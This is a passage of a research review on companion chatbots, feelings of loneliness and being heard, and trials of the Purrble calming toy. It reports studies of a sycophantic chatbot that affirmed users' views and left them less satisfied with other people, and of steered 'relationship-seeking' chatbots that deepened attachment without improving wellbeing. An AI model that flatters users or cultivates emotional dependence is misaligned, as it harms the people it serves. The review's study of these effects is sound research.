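Perceived performance, or competence in conversation, had a much smaller effect of 1 to 3 points.

This fits the theory of feeling heard, but the link between feeling heard and reduced loneliness is only a correlation. The researchers could randomly assign which chatbot people used, but not whether they felt heard. Someone in a good mood might both feel heard and report less loneliness. Someone whose loneliness had just lifted might also rate the chatbot more generously, since participants gave both ratings after the conversation.

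The chatbots also differed in more than warmth. Participants rated the assistant's performance at 68.9 and Jessie's at 82.3, so the two were not equally competent. The assistant had no human name, and each of its messages carried a notice that an AI system had generated it. The experiment is good evidence that a warm, personal style reduces momentary loneliness more than a formal one, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason.

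Study 5 tested whether people felt better simply because they had talked about themselves, or because the conversation distracted them from being lonely. De Freitas and colleagues report that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone accounts for the benefit. Talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal, which involves self-disclosure, and more than watching YouTube, which is distracting. This also strengthens the evidence that a companion helps more than YouTube, which was inconclusive in Study 2.

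### The effect of asking about loneliness

In most of these experiments, people rated their loneliness, talked to a friendly chatbot and then rated their loneliness again. Participants could easily have guessed that the researchers hoped the chatbot would reduce loneliness, and some may have reported feeling less lonely for that reason. The first questions may also have made people think about being lonely when they otherwise wouldn't have, leaving more loneliness for the chatbot to relieve.

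The researchers tested this by dropping the first set of questions in an experiment with 713 people. Those who had talked to Jessie averaged 25.6 afterwards, and those who had used the limited bot averaged 36.9. This 11.3-point difference (an effect size of 0.40) is no smaller than the 9.2 points in Study 4, so the first set of questions doesn't seem to have produced the effect.

Participants could still have guessed the study's purpose when they saw the loneliness questions, particularly after 15 minutes with such an attentive chatbot. A limited bot that turns down most requests is also frustrating to talk to, which might have raised loneliness scores in that group. The study did not measure loneliness beforehand, so nobody can check whether this happened.

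Repeated questioning probably affected the week-long study. The control group only answered a few questions a day, yet their loneliness fell steadily. The researchers suggest that a daily check-in may have felt caring. Another possibility is that people tend to report more distress the first time they answer questions about it than later.

### Who people think wrote the reply

A more direct way to study feeling heard is to keep a reply the same and change who people think wrote it. Researchers have done this mostly with single written replies, not conversations.

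Readers tend to prefer AI replies when they don't know who wrote them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), readers gave human replies an average empathy rating of 3.7 and replies from three language models between 4.1 and 4.2. The paper also cites a pooled estimate from 19 earlier comparisons, which favoured AI by about half a standard deviation.

Knowing that a reply came from AI can undo this advantage. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their own lives and sent them a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The replies were labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello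 and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that these two effects cancelled out when the labels were true, so people felt equally heard by the AI and the person.

The size of the label's effect varies. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that labelling medical advice as coming from an AI lowered its perceived empathy by 0.27 standard deviations. Advice labelled as joint work by a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone. Ovsyannikova and colleagues, however, found that outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when the replies were accurately labelled.

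Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, may have found part of the reason for the disagreement. They showed people advice for a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. In their first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, labelling the advice as AI-written made no reliable difference to its ratings. But almost a third of the original participants had failed to remember their instructions, which included what the label said. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. The AI label then lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality from 3.9 to 3.6 out of 5, and ratings of emotional empathy, the sense that the author shared the friend's feelings, from 3.4 to 3.1.

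GPT-4's advice still scored higher for quality and for understanding the friend's state of mind, whatever the label. So the label seems to matter when people notice it, and to matter most for the part of empathy that requires having feelings. But these participants were judging advice to an imaginary friend, and might have cared more about the author if the break-up had been their own.

### Choosing a human anyway

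Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot and can choose whether to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants a choice between human and AI replies. In three of their four studies, people imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, then picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "human" and "AI". In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond, knowing that they would later receive some of the replies.

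Participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies they received as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. The AI advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, and about 0.2 when the human replies came from a set selected for quality. It was 0.26 when the replies concerned people's own situations.

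The preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of participants in two of the studies chose AI most of the time. Some participants may have alternated between the decks out of curiosity, which would make a real preference look weaker. People rated only replies from the source they had picked, and in the fourth study they may have sent AI the situations they thought it would handle well, which could have raised its ratings. Random assignment would have avoided this problem but removed the choice that the researchers wanted to study.

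Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Wenger and colleagues are unsure whether people meant this literally or were answering as if the AI were a person. AI replies were not consistently rated higher than good human replies for how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the sender. The human writers were all strangers, so a reply from a close friend might have scored higher on both.

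## Trials of companion chatbots lasting several weeks

Using a chatbot for a few weeks seems to change people's loneliness very little. Across several randomised trials lasting two to six weeks, the clearest improvement came in a comparison of an app with a waiting list. Chatbots did no better than word games or a one-line diary, and a friendlier chatbot did no better than a more distant one. Some people became more attached to the chatbot, or more inclined to turn to one in future, without becoming less lonely.

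### Compared with a waiting list or ordinary life

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie that asks users how they feel and suggests activities. In autumn 2024 they randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges to get the app or join a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week for six weeks. Students reported using it on about five days every two weeks, and the researchers estimated typical use at 5 to 20 minutes a week.

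Loneliness fell in both groups during the term. It fell slightly faster among app users, by an extra 0.05 points per fortnight on a three-item scale, or about 0.15 points over the whole trial. App users also gained more in resilience and sense of belonging, and by week six their positive mood was higher than the waiting group's (an effect size of 0.33). The groups did not differ reliably in negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

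This evidence is weaker than the list of benefits suggests. For the outcomes that improved, the p-values for the diverging trends all lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after the usual corrections for testing eight main outcomes at once. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they had no active control, so students may have responded to the attention or to their own expectations. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish, and their colleague De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

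Flourish is also an unusual companion because Sunnie encourages students to pay someone a compliment or have a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these encounters explain part of the gain in belonging. If so, the app helped more by encouraging contact with other people than by substituting for it. Flourish Science has registered a larger trial, the *Study of Student Flourishing*, in which it plans to enrol 2,500 students and test whether adding a human buddy improves on the app alone.

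Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes Therabot, a therapy chatbot tested on people with diagnosed depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Therapy chatbots have a different purpose from companion chatbots, so good results for such a treatment would not show that ongoing companionship helps lonely people.

Another light comparison is to let the control group carry on as normal. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week trial in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for 10 minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

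### Compared with word games, a diary or another student

Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, in the comparison group, playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or social health at any point. Poor compliance can't explain the results, because participants took part on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof.

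With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm half that size.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After a week, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. This is some evidence against the worry that a companion removes the motive to seek people out. However, participants were not asked whose company they wanted, and people who want company may not find it.

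Guingrich and Graziano had predicted larger effects in people who saw Replika as more human. Those users said it had done more for their relationships, and the correlation reached 0.71 by the last day, but they scored no better on the separate social health scale. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may rate both its human qualities and its influence generously. Even among the word-game players, those who attributed more human qualities to the games reported larger effects on their social lives.

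Replika was not especially habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the 65 Replika users who replied had kept using it after the trial ended, compared with 62% of the word-game players who replied. Six of the 65 were still using Replika at the time of the survey. These figures can't rule out dependence in a small minority, but most people who start using a companion because a researcher asked them to evidently find it easy to stop.

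Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, recruited 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale beforehand and on day 15. Only those who had texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

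In the short term, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and Li told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking to AI. De Freitas and colleagues found the same in their one-week experiment, where the relief recurred each day but did not build up. The two teams therefore disagree less about the chatbot's effects than their headlines suggest.

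According to UBC Psychology, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel less lonely. This is a plausible challenge to the theory that feeling heard matters most, though the trial did not vary the chance to give support. The students who had texted each other were the most likely to continue after the study ended.

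De Freitas raises two objections to the comparison. The student pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is fair. A student someone has met on their own campus is a potential friend, so the result shouldn't be treated as a pure contrast between human and AI texts. But the earlier meeting doesn't explain why texting with Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day.

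Memory is probably not the explanation either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomized whether a chatbot remembered past conversations. Participants noticed the difference, but memory had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

The choice of participants is a more serious limit. First-year students are prone to loneliness but have many potential friends nearby. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot might be more valuable to people with fewer opportunities to meet others, such as isolated older adults.

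### Friendlier, flattering and talking chatbots

Other researchers gave almost everyone a chatbot and varied its character. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a chatbot tries harder to befriend its user. They modified Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose inner workings are open to researchers. Such a model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a further list, v, that shifts the model towards friendly, relationship-building replies, and added it at a chosen strength, λ:

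new activations = original activations + λ × v

At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user's life. At λ = −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. This method has an advantage over written instructions, because users can often override an instructed personality by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 British adults and assigned each to one of five strengths, from −1 to 1. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British political debates.

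The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot faded with use. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users' attachment did not fade in the same way. When asked each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher, and the gap widened over the month. At the end of the trial, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points.

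Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two had started to diverge. Most of these effects were strongest at λ = 0.5, below the maximum. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already had a λ of about 0.28.

Emotional and social health did not differ measurably between people who used the friendlier versions and those who used the more distant ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness with social connectedness, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude even a small effect of 0.2. This is much stronger evidence of no difference than Guingrich and Graziano's study of 155 people provided, but it concerns the effect of a chatbot's friendliness rather than the effect of using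 a chatbot at all.

People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, and the political group was slightly better off. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to one conversation or a month of them, so the people who talked only once may have differed from the others from the start.

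Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness about conversations ending rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. Each measure can only go up or down, so random fluctuation alone would put many people in that category. Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. Friendlier chatbots added about one such person for every 23 users, and combining a friendlier chatbot with emotional topics added about one for every 11. Feeling sad that the week's chats are over is also much milder than clinical dependence.

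A chatbot can also be appealing because it agrees with the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 1,364 Americans to take part in a three-week trial. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no chatbot. Users of the affirming version spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral version, but were less satisfied with those encounters (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

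Ibrahim and colleagues think that people began to judge friends and family against a very understanding chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points among users of the affirming chatbot. Their time with others had not changed, which is evidence against the chatbot simply replacing human contact over three weeks, but people might later find it easier to neglect friendships that satisfy them less. This comparison is between two styles of AI, so it doesn't establish that users of the affirming chatbot were worse off than people who used no chatbot.

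In a four-week study, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The nine resulting groups exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. People who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, but the differences were tiny, with regression coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 for loneliness and 0.07 to 0.11 for dependence. Greater warmth doesn't seem to explain the advantage of voice, since the text version produced the most empathetic replies.

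Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance on the chatbot compared with conversations about politics. These results need not conflict, because participants in Fang and colleagues' open-ended group could discuss their feelings whenever they liked.

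Even these findings are not quite simple comparisons of randomised groups, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time each person spent chatting, which the assigned medium affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If a voice encourages people to talk for longer, and talking for longer has its own effects, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect.

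### Assigned use and chosen use

In the best-known finding from the same study, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more problematic use of it. The link was strongest for dependence. These links all held after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start.

Unlike the medium and topic, the length of the chats was largely up to the participants, and events in their lives could affect it. Suppose Dana, the invented participant from earlier, splits up with her partner in the second week. She might talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes every evening and finish the month lonelier than she began. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not account for the break-up, which came later. She would add to the link between heavy use and loneliness whether the chatbot comforted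 her, made matters worse or did neither.

The same problem affects Fang and colleagues' finding that the advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users, because those users chose how much to use the chatbot. It also affects Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users, which did not assign people to use the app.

To study the effects of heavy use, Zhao and colleagues blocked access to AI assistants for 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned one group to lose access for two weeks and the other for a single day. During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. In a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial, which 442 people answered, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

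The benefit of stopping AI use was unrelated to how much time people said they had been spending with AI each day. If long daily sessions caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The result therefore casts some doubt on a causal reading of Fang and colleagues' finding, though people are poor judges of their own screen time. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may gradually become part of someone's routine, so that removing it changes more of their day.

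The trial has some weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Those who gave up AI for two weeks received an $80 bonus if they complied, while the others received less than $6, which may have affected how they felt or what they reported. Most importantly, participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues while AI was unavailable. Someone who gave up a companion might miss it more and have fewer people to turn to.

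Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their answer. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, only those who had wanted an AI rated its support as better than a human's. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it, whatever they had originally wanted.

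Trials that assign chatbots to a broad sample therefore include many people who would never have picked one. In Fang and colleagues' study, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Such trials may underestimate the comfort willing users get, and perhaps the attachment they form. Researchers could repeat Shi and colleagues' method over several weeks, first asking people whether they want a companion and then assigning one at random. That would show whether companions affect willing and unwilling users differently.

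### How the comparison changes the result

The table sets out the main trials. Differences in what each chatbot was up against explain much of the apparent disagreement.

| Trial | People | Assigned use | Compared with | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | at least 2 days a week for 6 weeks | waiting list | loneliness fell slightly faster |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | word games | no reliable difference in loneliness |
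| Li and colleagues | 296 | daily for 2 weeks | one-line journal or texting a student | no better than the journal, worse than the student |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | more distant versions of the chatbot | no difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | every other day for 3 weeks | neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI | less satisfaction with other people than with the neutral version |
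| Fang and colleagues | 981 | at least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | other media and topics | slightly less loneliness with voice than text |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | no AI for 2 weeks | no AI for 1 day | slightly less loneliness without AI |

In Li and colleagues' trial, the chatbot Sam was better than a journal at improving mood straight after use, equal to it at reducing loneliness over two weeks, and worse than a fellow student. Any one of these results would be misleading if reported alone.

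Cachia and colleagues included a waiting-list group, without which they might have credited Flourish with the whole fall in loneliness over the term. Fang and colleagues had no such group, and Kirk and colleagues' main comparisons have the same limit. Without a waiting-list group, talking to a chatbot might have helped or harmed both groups in a comparison even if they ended up equally healthy.

The right comparison for a chatbot depends on what else a person could turn to. For a student in a hall of residence, the alternative may be a neighbour, and the result from Li and colleagues suggests that talking to the neighbour is the better choice. Someone who is housebound and awake at three in the morning may have no alternative, so a waiting list would be a reasonable comparison. None of the trials in the table recruited people because they were isolated, so they provide little evidence about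 how such a person would fare.

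## Purrble, a soft robot for calming distress

Purrble, a plush toy with a simulated heartbeat, is designed mainly to help people calm down while they are upset, which is a narrower purpose than that of a companion chatbot. In the largest trial so far, young people with thoughts of self-harm who received a Purrble ended up with somewhat less difficulty managing their emotions than those still waiting for one. They were no less lonely, and there was no clear effect on self-harm. No published trial seems to have compared Purrble with an ordinary soft toy, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the heartbeat.

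### From a racing heartbeat to a purr

Petr Slovak, a human-computer interaction researcher at King's College London, worked with Katherine Isbister of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and others to develop the first version of Purrble for children. *Emotional regulation in children* (Slovak, 2022) describes how the charity Committee for Children and the company Sproutel turned the prototype into a commercial toy. It had sold more than 15,000 units by mid-2022.

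The toy has touch sensors in its ears, feet and back, a gyroscope that detects movement, and a motor that produces vibrations. Chubinidze, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support*, note that it has no screen, internet connection or artificial intelligence. Using it involves a short sequence, which its designers based on the process model of emotion regulation:

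1. Picking the toy up, shaking it or pressing its ears sets off a frantic heartbeat. This gives the user something to focus on other than whatever upset them, which is attentional deployment.
2. The sensors register calm stroking or hugging, and the heartbeat gradually slows. The user has to keep paying attention, because rough handling speeds it up again. Stroking something soft may also calm the body directly, as stroking a pet seems to, which is response modulation.
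3. After enough soothing, usually within a minute, the heartbeat changes to a steady purr. The user can tell that the soothing has worked, and can go on holding the purring toy for comfort.

The designers also hope for a slower, lasting change in how people handle their emotions, including when the toy is out of reach. Theofanopoulou, Isbister and colleagues suggest in *A Smart Toy Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation in Middle Childhood* that repeated success in calming down could convince children that emotions are controllable. Children might then rely less on habits such as brooding over a problem or hiding their feelings.

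### Why the user gives the care

Purrble's designers introduce it as an anxious creature that needs comfort from a human, rather than as a source of comfort. According to Slovak, taking a caregiver's perspective helps people calm down. It also gives them a reason to come back to the toy, since they may feel responsible for it, as children did for their Tamagotchis.

Some children described the effect in similar terms. A ten-year-old told Theofanopoulou and colleagues that calming the toy took up their whole mind and blocked out everything else. Another child liked to stress the toy on purpose and then soothe it. His mother thought this let him control an emotion in the toy that he couldn't control in himself.

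The caregiving account also predicts that some owners will feel guilty, and later studies found both the calming effect and the guilt.

### Children, students and patients without a comparison group

Theofanopoulou and colleagues published the first detailed home study in 2019. They lent prototypes to 11 British children aged 6 to 10, mostly living in deprived areas, for about a week. Ten used the toy deliberately to calm down, for example after an argument with a sibling. Four used it to cope with pain, such as the pain of having their hair brushed.

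The prototype recorded every touch, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories. Families used each toy for an average of 75 minutes a day, falling to 44 minutes over the last three days. The novelty may have worn off, or the children may have finished exploring what the toy could do. The sensors could not distinguish a child from a parent, or deliberate stroking from a sleeping child's touch.

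Every child was sad to give the toy back, and some hid it. After seeing this in the first three children, the researchers began telling families that the creature would return to its own family at the end of the week. They checked in with parents roughly one and four weeks later and heard of no lasting distress.

In *Feasibility, Perceived Impact, and Acceptability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, Williams, Freed and colleagues (2023) gave Purrbles to 78 Oxford students with moderate to severe anxiety. After seven weeks, the students' anxiety had fallen by 5.4 points on a scale from 0 to 21, a large within-group change. They also reported less difficulty regulating their emotions.

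However, the researchers chose students who were unusually anxious at the start, so some would probably have improved anyway. The study also ended with the university term, when exam pressure may have eased. A third of the students did not complete the final survey. Of those who did, 61% said Purrble had helped their mental health, or 41% of everyone who started.

In a smaller and shorter pilot, described in *Introducing a Smart Toy in Eating Disorder Treatment*, Chubinidze, Li and colleagues (2024) gave Purrbles to 26 patients aged 13 and over in intensive treatment for eating disorders. The 21 who returned their diaries used the toy about 25 times each over ten days. Some used it before meals, in therapy or during tube feeding. Of the other five, one stopped because Purrble reminded them of a bad experience with a similar toy, and three had moved to another ward as their condition worsened.

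These studies can't establish whether Purrble improves emotion regulation, but they show how people used it and when it didn't help. Some people in all three found it least useful when they were most upset. One parent said the toy came to mind only once the child had started to cool down from a meltdown. Some students couldn't bring themselves to reach for it when very distressed, and one patient was too angry to want soothing. Purrble may therefore suit rising or moderate distress better than a crisis.

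People also reacted differently to caring for Purrble. In the student trial, 29% of written survey responses described how caring for something else made it easier to calm down, while 7% mentioned guilt about "upsetting" the toy by waking it. Another 19% described anxiety caused by Purrble itself, such as when its heartbeat or sounds were overstimulating. One patient with an eating disorder said it was like having to look after another person when looking after yourself could already feel impossible.

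### Two planned comparisons with an ordinary toy

Slovak and others planned two experiments that could have separated the effects of Purrble's responses from the comfort of a soft toy, but they do not seem to have published results from either.

The first study, University College London's *Testing Self-regulation Effects of a 'Smart Toy'*, was designed to put 60 children aged 7 to 10 under mild stress. According to its registry entry, each child would have five minutes to prepare the end of a story and three minutes to tell it in front of a camera. The researcher would then announce a difficult arithmetic test and pretend that the camera had broken. During the delay, half the children would spend five minutes with the interactive prototype and half with the same toy without its vibrations. A wristband would record heart rate and skin conductance, so the results would not depend entirely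 on what the children said. The registry lists the study's status as unknown.

The second was a four-week home trial with at least 120 American children aged 8 to 10 whose parents reported some emotional or behavioural difficulties. Its protocol, *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence* (2021), describes an active control in which half of the families would receive an ordinary plush hedgehog with the same story about an anxious creature that needs care. In a preliminary test with 200 parents, the hedgehog was more appealing than Purrble, so better looks could not explain an advantage for the robot.

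The researchers decided against using switched-off Purrbles as the control. Families might have felt the electronics inside or found the real product online, and concluded that theirs was broken. Parents would not know that another group had a different toy, which matters because they would rate their children's behaviour every day.

The researchers finished the main data collection in May 2021 and planned to publish in 2022. The registry entry, King's College London's *An In-situ, Child-led Intervention To Promote Emotion Regulation Competence*, was last updated in March 2021 and lists the trial's status as unknown. In June 2026, *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, a paper by Slovak and others, cited only the protocol and stated that nobody had yet conducted a randomised trial of Purrble's efficacy. The child trial's results therefore appear to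 be unpublished five years after the main data collection ended. There could be many reasons, but disappointing results are less likely to be published than good ones, so the published record may be too favourable.

### The trial with LGBTQ+ young people

The June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* reports the largest trial of Purrble. Williams, Rhodes and colleagues recruited LGBTQ+ people aged 16 to 25 in the UK who had harmed themselves or thought about doing so in the previous month. Every participant first had a video call with a researcher to make a safety plan, which lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis.

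After three weeks of baseline surveys, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive a Purrble straight away or at the end of the 13-week study. They told people to use it as much or as little as they liked. The analysis covered 153 people, 76 with Purrble and 77 with safety planning alone. It compared average scores from the first three weeks with those from the last three, about two months after the Purrble group received the toy.

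| Measure | Purrble, before and after | Safety planning alone, before and after | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty regulating emotions (DERS-8, 8–40) | 27.9, 25.3 | 28.4, 28.6 | −3.04 (−4.92 to −1.16) | 29% against 14% |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0–27) | 15.4, 13.4 | 14.7, 15.2 | −2.60 (−4.02 to −1.19) | 32% against 9% |
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0–21) | 13.8, 12.0 | 13.7, 13.2 | −1.35 (−2.66 to −0.04) | 29% against 17% |

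The Purrble group did better on all three measures, although the evidence of a difference in anxiety was weak. Dividing the 3-point difference in emotion regulation by the spread of scores at the end of the trial gives an effect size of 0.42, or 0.64 using the narrower spread at the start. The differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing three outcomes.

Anxiety fell by 5.4 points among the Oxford students, but that trial had no comparison group. Purrble's advantage over safety planning was only 1.35 points on the same scale. Read alone, the student trial could therefore give a misleading picture of Purrble's effect on anxiety, though differences between the two groups of participants may explain some of the gap.

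On DERS-8, 22 of the 76 people with Purrble (29%) reliably improved, compared with 11 of the 77 without it (14%). Reliable improvement means a change larger than the noise in the questionnaire could easily explain. The difference amounts to roughly one extra improvement for every seven people who receive the toy, but this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about one in four to one in 55. Most people with a Purrble did not reliably improve, and seven got reliably worse, compared with ten in the other group.

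### No clear effect on self-harm or loneliness

Williams, Rhodes and colleagues found no significant effect on thoughts of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or acts of self-harm in the past week, which participants reported in separate questions. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because the trial was designed to detect a change in emotion regulation, and the self-harm analysis used data from only one week near the start and one near the end. A larger trial with self-harm as its main outcome would be needed to test for a benefit.

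The paper also compares the cost of a Purrble, about £31 with delivery, with the £809 average hospital cost of an episode of self-harm in England. The comparison doesn't show that Purrble saves hospitals money, because the trial did not find that it prevents self-harm.

Loneliness did not differ between the groups either. Purrble's benefit, if real, therefore seems closer to that of a calming exercise than to company.

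A bigger problem for the designers' theory is that people with a Purrble did not report shifting their attention away from upsetting things more than the other group did. They were also no more hopeful about reaching their goals. The attention questions covered people's general habits and appeared in only three of the surveys, so they could have missed a few minutes of distraction with the toy. Still, the trial provides stronger evidence that Purrble helps than it does for the designers' explanation of how it helps.

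### A possible difference by gender identity

About half of the participants were transgender or gender-diverse. Among cisgender participants, Purrble lowered DERS-8 scores by 5.01 points compared with safety planning alone. Among transgender and gender-diverse participants, the difference was 1.08 points and not statistically significant. The pattern was similar for anxiety.

This could be an important limit, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers added the comparison after registering the trial, though before analysing the data. The difference between the two groups was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.057). The estimate for transgender and gender-diverse participants is also imprecise, with a margin of error from a benefit of nearly 4 points to a harm of 1.5, so their true benefit could be as large as the trial average.

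One clue is that the two groups initially rated Purrble as equally engaging and suitable for them, but ratings then fell faster among transgender and gender-diverse participants. Williams, Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's youth advisory group had no transgender members. MindTech, a research centre involved in the wider project, reports that the team is now investigating the difference.

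### Guilt about leaving the toy alone

The trial recorded no serious harm from Purrble. Researchers stepped in to support three people in distress, one with Purrble and two without, and all three attributed their distress to events outside the trial. However, some participants felt guilty about not using the toy. The researchers reassured them that there was no right way to use it and encouraged them to switch it off. The paper doesn't report how many participants felt guilty, and the trial had no questionnaire for guilt.

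The guilt is a side effect of making the user a caregiver. It seems mild, and Purrble has an off switch and doesn't send messages asking its owner to return. But people who already feel they are failing to cope, whom Purrble is supposed to help, may be the most likely to feel bad about neglecting a toy.

### A second trial, on an eating disorder waiting list

Chubinidze and colleagues tested Purrble with 39 adults waiting for eating disorder treatment in London. They randomly assigned 20 to receive one for four weeks and 19 to wait as usual. Among the 37 who stayed in the trial, DERS-8 scores fell from 30.6 to 28.6 with Purrble and from 31.5 to 31.4 without it. Neither this difference in trends nor the difference in anxiety was statistically significant.

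These results don't contradict the larger trial. The Purrble group improved by about 2 points more on DERS-8, but with fewer than 20 people in each group, the smaller trial could easily have missed even a real effect of 3 points. It was also shorter, and its purpose was to find out whether a larger trial would be practical.

The change in depression did significantly favor Purrble (p = 0.043), but this was one of five outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several. Depression scores fell by 0.8 points in the Purrble group and rose by 0.8 in the waiting group, so about half of the apparent benefit came from the waiting group getting worse. Twelve people answered a later survey, after both groups had received the toy. Ten planned to keep using it, while others found it childish or not enough for their needs.

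### How much is due to the toy itself

Both randomised trials relied on participants' own ratings, and participants knew whether they had a Purrble, so their expectations may have affected their answers. The protocol for the larger trial, *Enhancing emotion regulation with an in situ socially assistive robot*, describes it as single-blind, but this can't have applied to the participants.

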